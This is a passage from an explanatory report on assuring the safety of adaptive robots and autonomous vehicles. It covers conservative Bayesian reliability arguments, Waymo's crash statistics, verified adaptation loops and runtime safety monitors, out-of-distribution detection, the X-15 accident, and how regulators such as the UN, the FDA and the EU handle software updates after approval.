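(0.9 + 0.1 × 1 × 0) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.90

A system's safe operation in summer adds no confidence that it will be safe in winter unless someone gives a reason why a fault that matters in winter would probably have appeared in summer.

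Software updates cause a similar loss. Suppose an update does not change the lorry's existing behaviour but has a 5% chance of adding a new fault, which in the worst case causes an accident in the next year. The guarantee falls from 0.974 to 0.925. If the chance of a new fault is above about 7.6%, the guarantee is lower than it was before the lorry first moved.

Companies usually release an update because they think it is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian methods to work out how far an old system's record can support confidence in a replacement believed to be better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to autonomous vehicles that move to new conditions, such as from autumn and winter to spring and summer. The assessor must also supply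 the probability that the new situation is at least as safe as the old one.

As a simplified example, suppose that out of 100 equally likely possibilities, the old version is safe in 90 and the new version is at least as safe as the old one in 95. In the worst case, the old version was safe in all five possibilities where the update made things worse. This is plausible because a good system is easier to make worse than a bad one. The new version is then certain to be safe in only 85 of the 100.

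A long safe record for the old version rules out the ten possibilities in which it was unsafe. That leaves 85 out of 90, or 94.4%. Further driving by the old version can't raise this figure, because the remaining doubt is about the update.

The remaining confidence has to come from the new version's own operation. If "safe" here means free of dangerous faults, the formula shows that one safe period raises confidence from 94.4% to 98.6%. Without the old version's record, confidence would rise from 85% to only 95.9%. The old record therefore helps, but it can't replace a cautious release.

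### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis have had crashes, so an argument that relies on a crash-free record doesn't apply to them. They have also driven enough miles for ordinary statistics to estimate their crash rate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

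Luck is not a plausible explanation for the lower injury count. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries over that distance, and 82% fewer is about 37. With a count of 37, allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is between about 75% and 87%. A more serious doubt is whether the human drivers were comparable, since Waymo did the analysis itself. But to explain the whole difference, the comparison would have to overstate the danger of human driving more than fivefold. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service, on the roads and in the conditions where it ran, injured fewer people than human drivers would have.

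It is much weaker evidence about deaths. By the 3/n rule, even a record with no deaths over that distance would only just show that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers.

The 82% is also an average over several years of software versions. If the newest version had driven 5 million of the 270 million miles and was twice as likely to injure someone as earlier versions, the overall reduction would be 81.7% instead of 82%, a difference too small to notice. A higher risk on new roads could also go unnoticed in the average. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

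The record may be better evidence about the company than about any one version of its software. Waymo updated its cars and expanded its service during those miles, and the overall injury rate stayed low, which supports the claim that the company usually handles change well. Better evidence for that claim would be the injury rate in the first million miles after each major update. One update wouldn't be enough, since human drivers would cause fewer than one injury over that distance. But fifty updates together would cover 50 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about 38 injuries and cars with an 82% lower rate would cause about seven. If the pooled figure were closer to 38, the cars would be much riskier just after updates than they are on average.

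### Confirmation and false precision

Critics of assurance cases object that a company writes its case to get permission, so it will look for evidence that it is right. Defeaters and counter-cases are meant to prevent this, but the same company usually writes those too, and it can easily list only doubts it already knows how to answer. Paying independent people to write the counter-case helps. An outsider can also ask for an example of a defeater that delayed a release. If the company can't produce one after several years, its engineers may be exceptionally good, or they may not have looked hard enough for defeaters.

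Another objection is that a guarantee of 0.974 looks more exact than it is, because it depends on a prior probability of 0.9 that somebody had to judge. One remedy is to show how much the guarantee changes when that prior changes.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Guarantee for the next period after one safe period | After five safe periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
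| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The choice of prior probability makes a large difference after one period but much less after five, so two people who disagreed at the start may be able to agree on the next decision.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, showed that simple attempts to assess autonomous vehicles conservatively can be too optimistic. They also warned against basing safety claims on a fall in how often human drivers take over from test cars.

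Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with incomplete logs. A system that decides when a car should brake can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real hazard. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data cautiously. Better logs take more work, because after the car brakes somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

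Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. Numbers are still useful, but each one needs to be stated with its conditions. For the mining lorry, the assessor could write that the probability of a safe second year is at least 0.97, provided that the prior probability of 0.9 was justified, the lorry stays on the same routes in similar weather, and nobody changes its software.

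## How can a robot's own adaptation be kept within limits set beforehand?

Unlike the mining lorry, a self-adapting robot may change its behaviour several times in a shift without waiting for an assessor. Engineers can't list every change in advance, but they can decide which ones to forbid and build components that enforce those limits. A regulator or buyer can then examine the limits before the robot is deployed.

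### The adaptation loop and its extra step

Most self-adapting software follows a pattern called MAPE-K, which researchers at IBM proposed in the early 2000s for self-managing computer systems. The letters stand for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and the knowledge those four steps share. The loop sits above the ordinary control software. For example, the control software steers a robot round a chair, while the loop changes how the robot steers if a wheel starts to drag. The loop takes time to run, and *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) notes that conventional versions don't suit control software that runs 20 to 50 times a second, so a robot needs something faster for emergencies.

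RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that started in January 2024, adds a step called Legitimate between the planning and execution steps of MAPE-K, making it MAPLE-K. This step verifies a planned change before the robot carries it out. The project also puts a "trustworthiness checker" alongside the robot's controller to test during operation whether the assumptions behind that verification still hold. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's progress page on the European Commission's CORDIS site, adaptation cannot be "boundless", and the robot must stay at least as safe as it was before adapting.

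One of the project's four industrial cases is a robot that dismantles laptops for refurbishment. *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the robot unsnaps the casing, removes the small screws one by one, and then takes off the screen cable, peeling away bits of tape. Some screws are too tight, and others have damaged heads. *UNMAKE* (2026), which concerns a two-armed disassembly robot, explains that a fixed sequence works badly in such cases because a screw the controller wrongly treats as removed can block a later step.

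The loop might deal with such a screw as follows (the numbers are invented). In the *monitor* step, the software records that the screwdriver has turned but the screw hasn't risen. The *analyse* step compares the readings with earlier failures and attributes the problem to a worn screw head. The *plan* step proposes pressing down with 55 newtons instead of 20. The *Legitimate* step tries this on a digital twin, a simulation that receives data from the real machine, and rejects it because anything above 40 newtons could push the frame into the battery. The *plan* step then proposes a different screwdriver bit at 30 newtons, which passes, and the *execute* step carries it out. The software adds the result to the shared *knowledge* for use on the next worn screw.

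The simulation assumed a clamp was holding the laptop still. If the laptop slides during the real attempt, the trustworthiness checker should stop the arm, even though the plan passed.

In *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, Baxter, van Acker and colleagues separate planning from verification because a neural network used for planning can make the robot more adaptable but can't always ensure that a plan meets the safety requirements. They therefore rule out a neural network for the Legitimate step, which verifies the plan. They would let a second loop adapt the planner, but never the Legitimate step. For example, the laptop robot may find new ways to remove a screw but may not raise the 40-newton limit.

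### What the project has measured

Baxter and colleagues tried the loop on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot that navigates by lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Debris on the robot can block part of the laser's view, so the robot steers by an incomplete or outdated map. Their software averages recent scans to estimate which directions are blocked, plans the shortest series of turns that would bring the hidden areas into view, and has the robot make those turns as it drives. If the Legitimate step rejects the plan, the robot uses a default plan known to be safe.

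The robot often navigated effectively with much of its view blocked, though more slowly. The physical tests exposed two problems the simulations had missed. Noise in the real lidar looked like brief obstructions and made the robot spin unnecessarily. The lidar's driver software also deviated from its specification, so the loop had difficulty distinguishing a blocked beam from one that had met nothing within range. Baxter and colleagues thought extra checks on the data could solve both problems, but a Legitimate step that relied on the same simulation would also have missed these problems.

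The tests themselves therefore need to be checked. *UAMTERS* (2026) does this for RoboSAPIENS by mutation analysis, in which engineers deliberately introduce small faults and measure how well the tests detect them. If the tests miss half of these faults, they probably miss many real ones too.

In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty*, Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues (2024) had a smaller TurtleBot send each planned movement to a digital twin on a remote computer and carry it out only if the twin approved. One rule requires the robot to be able to brake within the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. Another limits the gap between the robot's wheel speed and its actual speed, a gap that grows on mud, sand or a greasy floor. In experiments with the real robot, the twin cut this gap by up to 41% compared with the standard navigation software.

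That figure is a best case, and it measures how well the robot keeps to its intended speed, which is only indirectly related to accidents. The arrangement also depends on a fast connection. At 2 metres per second, a robot travels a metre for every half-second it waits for a reply.

In the project's human-robot case, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg is testing a robot arm that works at full speed when nobody is near. As a person approaches, it slows to the highest speed considered acceptable for the body part it might touch. The institute's *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry* calls the first findings promising but gives no figures.

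The measured results mostly concern single parts of the loop or small research robots. RoboSAPIENS aims for technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which means validation in a laboratory, and scheduled tests of its complete platform on four laboratory-scale cases for September 2025 to December 2026. Outside the project, *MAPE-KV* puts a similar gate between planning and execution, using the proof checker Lean. The gate stopped every unsafe plan observed in a simulation with five robots, but the paper presents this only as initial evidence that the idea is feasible.

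### A simple monitor for a complex controller

A safety monitor is a simpler component that watches a complex controller and switches to a fallback controller when the robot approaches a limit. The complex controller does the everyday driving and may contain machine learning. The fallback does much less, perhaps only braking, so engineers can verify it thoroughly. An early version is the Simplex architecture, which keeps a backup controller ready in case the main one behaves unexpectedly (*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, 2026).

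The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while recovery is still possible. At each check, it calculates whether the fallback could keep the robot safe if it took over now, and whether it could still do so at the next check. If waiting until the next check would be too late, the monitor must switch immediately, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. It should return control only when there is a comfortable safety margin, or the robot will jerk back and forth between the two controllers.

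In TIGARS, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended safety monitors because these reduce how much people need to trust machine learning. If the monitor and fallback work, an assessor doesn't have to show that the neural network always chooses well. But they also warned against assuming that components fail independently. For example, mud on a camera lens can blind both the monitor and the main controller if they use the same camera.

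In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to build run-time assurance. It presents this as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers establish before a flight that a complex function is safe. The practice also covers off-the-shelf functions whose makers did not follow traditional aerospace standards. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might level the wings, climb or fly home. A paper on the revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues gives the title of an earlier version, which the 2021 title broadened from unmanned aircraft to aircraft in general.

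*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) takes the same approach, pairing a learned spacecraft controller with a verified shield that accounts for adaptation. Shojaei's reason is that rule-based control can be certified but is brittle, while learned control is capable but hard to verify.

A robot may need several kinds of monitor. An *environment monitor* checks whether conditions are still within the operational design domain, for instance by measuring rain or the grip of the floor. A *health monitor* checks the robot itself. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026), a five-kilogram robot patrols a small labyrinth, and the monitor compares its measurements with sets of safe states the researchers calculated beforehand. A single set for the whole mission was too complex to compute, so they calculated one for each part of the labyrinth.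 The monitor reports the robot as healthy only if it passes every check. A *behaviour monitor* checks what the robot is doing or about to do, such as driving at a certain speed towards a wall.

Engineers can now prove a good deal about the monitor itself. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for people and robots working together, with proofs that it prevents unsafe work from continuing and intervenes no more than necessary. The computer runs the same definitions that appear in the proofs, so no errors can arise from translating between them. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot, and the proofs assume that its description of danger is correct, which it may not be.

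### The same limit on dry ground and on ice

Suppose a delivery robot's fallback is to brake in a straight line. Its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The reaction time includes the wait for the monitor's next check. The table shows the result at 2 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

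| Surface | Deceleration | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement | 2 m/s² | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| Wet leaves | 1 m/s² | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| Ice | 0.5 m/s² | 0.6 m | 4.0 m | 4.6 m |

The engineers set the monitor to brake whenever an obstacle is 2 metres ahead. On dry pavement, the robot stops with 40 centimetres to spare. On ice, it brakes at the same point and hits the obstacle at 1.6 metres per second, which is most of its original speed. The monitor worked as designed, and any proof about its code is still valid, but the designers assumed a deceleration of 2 m/s², which the robot can't reach on ice.

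A fixed limit of 4.6 metres would be safe on all three surfaces, but on a busy pavement there is nearly always something within 4.6 metres, so the robot would hardly move. The engineers could lower the speed instead. Solving the formula for v gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a 2-metre limit on stopping distance and a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the highest safe speed is 1.27 metres per second. A robot that never exceeds 1.25 metres per second would be safe on ice but needlessly slow in summer.

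The robot could also estimate the grip and adjust its own limit, either by braking gently from time to time or, as Betzer and colleagues did, by comparing wheel speed with actual speed. This is more efficient, but the monitor then depends on an estimate. The robot can't tell from a good measurement on dry paving how much grip it will have on a frozen puddle five metres ahead. A sensible compromise is to let the robot lengthen the braking limit at any time, but never shorten it below a minimum that people have set for the day's weather.

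The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a pedestrian walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, she covers nearly 2 metres during the 1.3 seconds the robot needs to stop on dry pavement, so the monitor should act at about 3.6 metres. On ice, it should act at about 11 metres. Rules for factory robots account for people's movement. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) follows the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 and bases the required separation on the person's speed, the reaction time, the robot's deceleration and an allowance for sensing errors. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the distance formulas into a binding annex.

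### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can write rules for conditions they expect, such as ice. A robot needs a more general warning for conditions nobody listed, triggered when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data.

In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for two RoboSAPIENS cases. They trained a neural network to predict a machine's motion and then reconstruct its own prediction. If the reconstruction is poor, the prediction is probably unlike anything in the training data. As a second signal, they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its predictions varied.

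They tested it on a simulated ferry, in software that also trains ships' captains, and on a simulated office robot. The ferry met wind, waves and currents partway through 20-minute runs. The researchers added noise to the office robot's readings of its own position and speed for 80 seconds. The table shows how often each method raised a false alarm when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar periods.

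| False alarms in ordinary conditions | Ferry | Office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Prediction error alone | 7.3% | 12.0% |

The gap between the methods was much larger when thresholds were chosen in advance, as they would have to be on a real robot. The full detector then scored 94% for the ferry and the simpler method 64%, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

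Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a problem when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose the ferry's detector checks conditions once a minute, and they are unfamiliar in one minute out of a thousand. Over a thousand minutes, it would raise about 50 false alarms and one real one. About 98% of its alarms would be false, so the crew would soon stop paying attention to them.

The network's own confidence was an unreliable sign of whether a period was familiar. For the ferry, most of the periods flagged as unfamiliar also had high uncertainty. For the office robot, the network was confident about every period, including the 51% it flagged. Isaku and colleagues suspected that a lack of variety in the training data had made it overconfident. They also tried to collect unfamiliar data from a real robot, but found it difficult and potentially unsafe to introduce faults into a physical machine. Sandy floors,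 oily floors and glass obstacles might be alternatives.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers record 99 ordinary trips and score how strange each one is, for example by its reconstruction error. They rank the scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold. If the next trip is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alarm. In general, for n trips and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is score number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

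The guarantee holds even if the neural network is bad, but it requires the trips to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Successive camera frames from one trip don't meet this condition because they resemble each other, so the engineers should score whole trips. A change of season also breaks exchangeability. The 5% is an average, so the rate could be 1% on quiet streets and 20% outside a school.

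The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, not the share of unfamiliar trips the detector will catch. A trip over black ice, for example, may get a score too low to raise an alarm because black ice looks like wet pavement. Very low false-alarm rates also require a lot of data, since a rate of one in a million takes 999,999 ordinary trips.

Engineers also use conformal prediction to add a margin to an estimate. For example, they might measure 99 stops and add enough to the robot's estimated stopping distance to cover 95% of future stops. The margin matters most on ice, but that coverage isn't guaranteed there if all 99 stops were on dry pavement.

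### The X-15 accident

Adaptation can itself be dangerous. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over the Californian desert, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It was the only one of the three X-15s built that had the MH-96, an adaptive flight control system made by Honeywell.

The X-15 flew both in dense air and in air so thin that its tail surfaces had almost no effect. Its MH-96 controller therefore had to adjust its gain, which is how strongly it moved the tail to correct a given error. Thinner air required a higher gain. The MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which indicated that the gain was near its limit, and then held it there.

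On Adams's last flight, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls. He apparently misread an instrument and may have had vertigo, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a steep, upside-down dive that still seemed recoverable. The MH-96 then began a violent oscillation in pitch. The tail was already moving as fast as its machinery allowed, which left little capacity for the pilot's commands. The gain stayed too high as the air thickened, and the aircraft broke apart under the load.

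The accident board attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread instrument and possible vertigo, so the adaptive system was only one of several causes. The aircraft had survived 64 earlier flights with the system, but by the 3/n rule, those flights could show only that the chance of losing the aircraft was below about one in 21 per flight.

The method for adapting the gain relied on the oscillation staying small enough for the system to correct in time. A separate component could have imposed a maximum gain for each air pressure, whatever the adaptive system calculated, though we don't know whether that would have saved Adams. The accident also shows why a fallback needs its own means of control. The pilot was the fallback, but the adaptive system was using the tail he needed. A delivery robot's emergency brake should likewise work even if the main controller is sending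 commands to the motors as fast as it can.

### The cost of caution

A monitor that stops a robot too readily also does harm. Suppose it makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. In an eight-hour shift it makes 288,000 checks, so the robot will stop needlessly about three times. If someone has to restart it in person each time, the operator may decide the robot isn't worth having, and workers have a reason to switch the monitor off.

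The engineers could require three warnings in a row before the robot brakes. This would filter out many momentary glitches but add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. On dry pavement at 2 metres per second, the stopping distance would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 metres, which would use up the whole margin in the earlier example.

Better sensing can reduce unnecessary stops without shortening the distance between robots and people. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), researchers recorded lidar data and robot movements while a robot made ten motors with workers nearby. To avoid exposing anyone to an untested system, they replayed the recording under different safety strategies and added up the downtime each would have caused. The results suggest that three-dimensional sensing allows tighter safety zones with fewer unnecessary stops, but the researchers did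 not attempt full safety certification.

The zones can also adapt to how people use a workplace. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robots that stop when a person enters an inner zone and run at full speed when an outer zone is clear. Between the two boundaries, the robot's speed rises evenly with the person's distance. If the boundaries were 1 and 3 metres away, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2 metres away. The researchers track where people usually stand, propose new zones, and compare the old and new layouts for cost, production time and space. This is a good way to save floor space, but a visitor may walk where no employee ever does. So observed habits can justify enlarging a zone or moving a workbench, but not shrinking a zone below the stopping distance.

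### Whether to freeze learning

The simplest way to limit a robot's learning is to forbid it once the robot is in use. Every robot in the fleet then runs the software that the testers examined, and engineers can reproduce a fault from one robot on another. An attacker can't teach the robot unsafe behavior by staging scenes in front of it. Forbidding learning also prevents "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. For example, a robot that learns to open a new kind of gate might get worse at noticing dogs, and testers might not think to check for that. Some regulators also restrict safety functions that change themselves.

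A company that freezes its robots' software can still collect recordings from the fleet, retrain the software offline, test it, re-examine the affected claims in the assurance case and release an update. But the robots have to use the old version until the update arrives. In one RoboSAPIENS case, a ship's hull has been lengthened, so a model of the original ship would predict its motion badly from the first voyage.

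For most robots, it is reasonable to freeze some parts and let others adapt. A delivery robot could adjust its speed, route and estimate of grip at any time, within ranges that engineers have tested. Its learned perception and planning would change only through updates. So would the monitor, the fallback and the Legitimate step, but those updates would need stricter approval because everything else depends on these three parts.

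Even tested ranges can be inadequate because settings interact. Ten settings with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, far more than anyone can test before deployment. This is the best argument for a step like Legitimate, which has to verify only the combination the robot would use next. That verification is still hard to do well. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda to 2030 co-written by several RoboSAPIENS researchers, lists verifying adaptive behaviour under uncertainty as an open problem. Until researchers solve it, an operator who can't get convincing evidence about the Legitimate step would do better to allow fewer settings to change.

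## How do regulators approve a machine that will change after approval?

A headlamp normally needs approval only once. In countries that use type approval, an authority tests a sample lamp against fixed limits on brightness and beam shape, and the manufacturer commits to making every later lamp the same. A robotaxi could pass a similar test in March and be running different software in April. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval poorly suits such vehicles, because updates change their behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

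Some regulators have started to approve a product together with its maker's process for changing it, so that they don't have to repeat the whole approval after every update. If a company released an update every month and a full review took one team two months, the backlog would grow by a month's work every month, and the cars would keep flaws that the company had already repaired. Approving the process moves part of the examination from the machine to the people who will look after it, which is close to what the TIGARS researchers recommended.

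### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts with a shared technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country in that group decides whether to turn it into national law. A country that decides it cannot adopt the template must tell the forum why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

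R185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, but not pavement robots or factory arms. The vehicle must be able to do all the driving within its operational design domain, though a person may have to take over when it leaves that domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

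Through its *safety management system*, the company has to show that it can find and control risks from the first design until the last vehicle is out of service. An auditor looks at who is responsible for safety, how staff report problems, and how the company trains people and learns from events on the road.

In the *safety case*, the manufacturer has to show that a particular automated driving feature is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The approval authority then reviews it. Nobody has set a numerical standard for that driver, so two companies could meet the requirement with quite different crash rates. Under draft guidance, manufacturers would explain how they define the driver and allow for national differences. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, called the comparison insufficient without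 objective criteria.

The *tests* must supply evidence for the safety case from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible. The authority can then run confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, the assessor chooses scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case, and these scenarios can lie inside, at the edge of, or outside the operational design domain. Under a related proposal, the manufacturer would have to explain the cause of any crash during testing and, if the driving system contributed, provide evidence that it had dealt with the problem before approval.

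Confirmatory tests are too few to measure safety directly. By the 3/n rule, 60 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, even if the runs were a fair sample of real driving. The tests are more useful as a check on the manufacturer's honesty and competence. If the manufacturer claims in its safety case that a car copes with heavy rain, and the car fails the assessor's first rain scenario, the assessor has reason to doubt the other claims too.

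*Monitoring in service* has to show whether the claims still hold in traffic. Manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on serious events, and report periodically on wider trends. Consumer Reports wants these reports to include the distance driven, because twelve crashes in one million miles is ten times the rate of twelve in ten million.

Regulators would like to detect safety problems before they cause crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that tested how well various safety indicators separated crashes from normal driving. It used SHRP2, a collection of data from human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving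 about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is promising, but robotaxis may keep different distances from human drivers and crash for different reasons, so the indicator also needs to be tested on robotaxi records.

R185 will take effect around 30 January 2027, unless enough members object to block it during the six-month period that the United Nations opened on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) was closer, with an estimate of late 2026 or early 2027. A country can opt out by objecting, or delay by giving notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it takes effect. The drafters plan for the forum to adopt the official guidance in March 2027, so the first applications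 may arrive before the guidance does.

Approval under R185 may also be only one of several permissions needed. In the UK, the international standards will inform the approval stage, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate authorisation, operator licensing and supervision in use (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). A British regulator could therefore restrict a service without reopening the vehicle's type approval.

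### When the software changes

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), covers software updates for vehicles in general. It requires a manufacturer to have a certified software update management system, a set of processes for planning, checking, recording and delivering updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything an authority approved. A new colour scheme for the navigation screen probably doesn't. If new braking software would change the approved performance, the manufacturer must get an extension or a new approval from the authority before releasing it.

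R156 also covers how updates are delivered. The vehicle must verify that an update is genuine and, if installation fails, return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The owner must be told about the update. For software that matters to an approval, manufacturers can use an identification number called an RXSWIN, which lets an inspector compare the software in a car with the approved version. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a newer series of amendments makes the number mandatory for updates after a vehicle's registration.

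Deciding which updates matter is the difficult part. Suppose a robotaxi company retrains its pedestrian detector, and average accuracy rises. The retrained version may still make mistakes that the old one didn't, as the network-traffic experiment in TIGARS showed. If the company treats every retraining as a major change, it will wait months for improvements, but if it treats a retraining as minor whenever the average score rises, it could release a version that misses people in wheelchairs more often.

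R185 does not fully settle how to handle changes after approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list for the second phase of negotiations includes "system updates and thresholds" and the adaptation of software parameters. That phase opens in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its draft proposals are due by January 2029. A manufacturer that applies in 2027 will have to agree with its authority on which updates need another review, and an authority in a neighbouring country may decide differently.

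In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a way to reduce the number of reviews. A manufacturer would have an AI management system covering its training data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. An authority would examine those processes, and the manufacturer would then not need re-approval for each model update. This would be quick, but it would remove one occasion for an outsider to look at the new model itself.

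At about the same time, Japan raised a problem that makes the Dutch idea harder to apply. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to choosing what to do. When engineers retrain a separate pedestrian detector, they can at least start by rechecking the claims about detecting pedestrians. But retraining an end-to-end system on roadworks could alter how the car behaves at a school crossing. A threshold based on which component changed would then treat every update as major. It would be better to base the threshold on how much the car's behaviour changes across a large set of scenarios, though the set will always omit some.

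The company that sells a car may not have written its driving software, so the UK government and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered approving driving systems separately, as tyres are. One audit could then serve several car models. But a supplier might withhold information from the car's manufacturer, and it could be unclear which of them was responsible for showing that an update worked with a particular set of brakes and cameras.

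### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with changes that its maker already plans to make later. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. It can then make the planned changes without applying again, provided that it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

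The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, and the FDA advises companies to keep them few and specific enough to test. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate the result and deliver the update. It includes the criteria each new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

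A powered exoskeleton that helps people walk after a stroke might use software to detect when the wearer is starting a step. The manufacturer expects to retrain this software as it gathers data from more patients. Its plan might require each new version to detect at least 98% of steps in 200 patients whose data the engineers did not use for training (the numbers are invented), and to do no worse than the old version for any group of patients in the protocol. If a new version detects 99% of steps overall but does worse than the old one for people who use a cane, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

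A plan generally has to keep the device within its intended use, so using the exoskeleton for children, or on stairs if the original approval covered only level floors, would fall outside it. A company also can't change the acceptance criteria after disappointing results and continue under the plan. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally needs a new submission.

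This arrangement gives a regulator something definite to examine. An FDA reviewer can ask why the threshold is 98% and who chose the 200 patients, and can insist on better answers before the first device reaches a hospital. However, the arrangement only works for foreseeable changes.

The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system must undergo a conformity assessment, in which its provider, or sometimes an outside body, verifies that it meets the law's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) exempts certain changes to systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The provider must have determined those changes by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

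That exemption covers only systems that continue to learn, but the Act also limits substantial modifications to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. A planned update to a frozen model may therefore not need a new assessment either. The Act requires less detail than the FDA does about retraining protocols and acceptance criteria, and a provider that is allowed to assess its own system does not need outside approval for its plan. The plan would be useless if an entry such as "we will improve the model regularly" were enough, so much will depend on how strictly assessors and courts read the requirement for a detailed description.

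The AI Act has limited reach over the robots discussed so far, because its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles or certified aircraft, which follow their own laws. For AI used as a safety component in other regulated products, those requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council both supported 2 August 2028. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline that accompanies ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The negotiations also dealt with the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, so the maker of a factory robot has to check which of the two governs a particular change.

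### Learned safety functions in machinery

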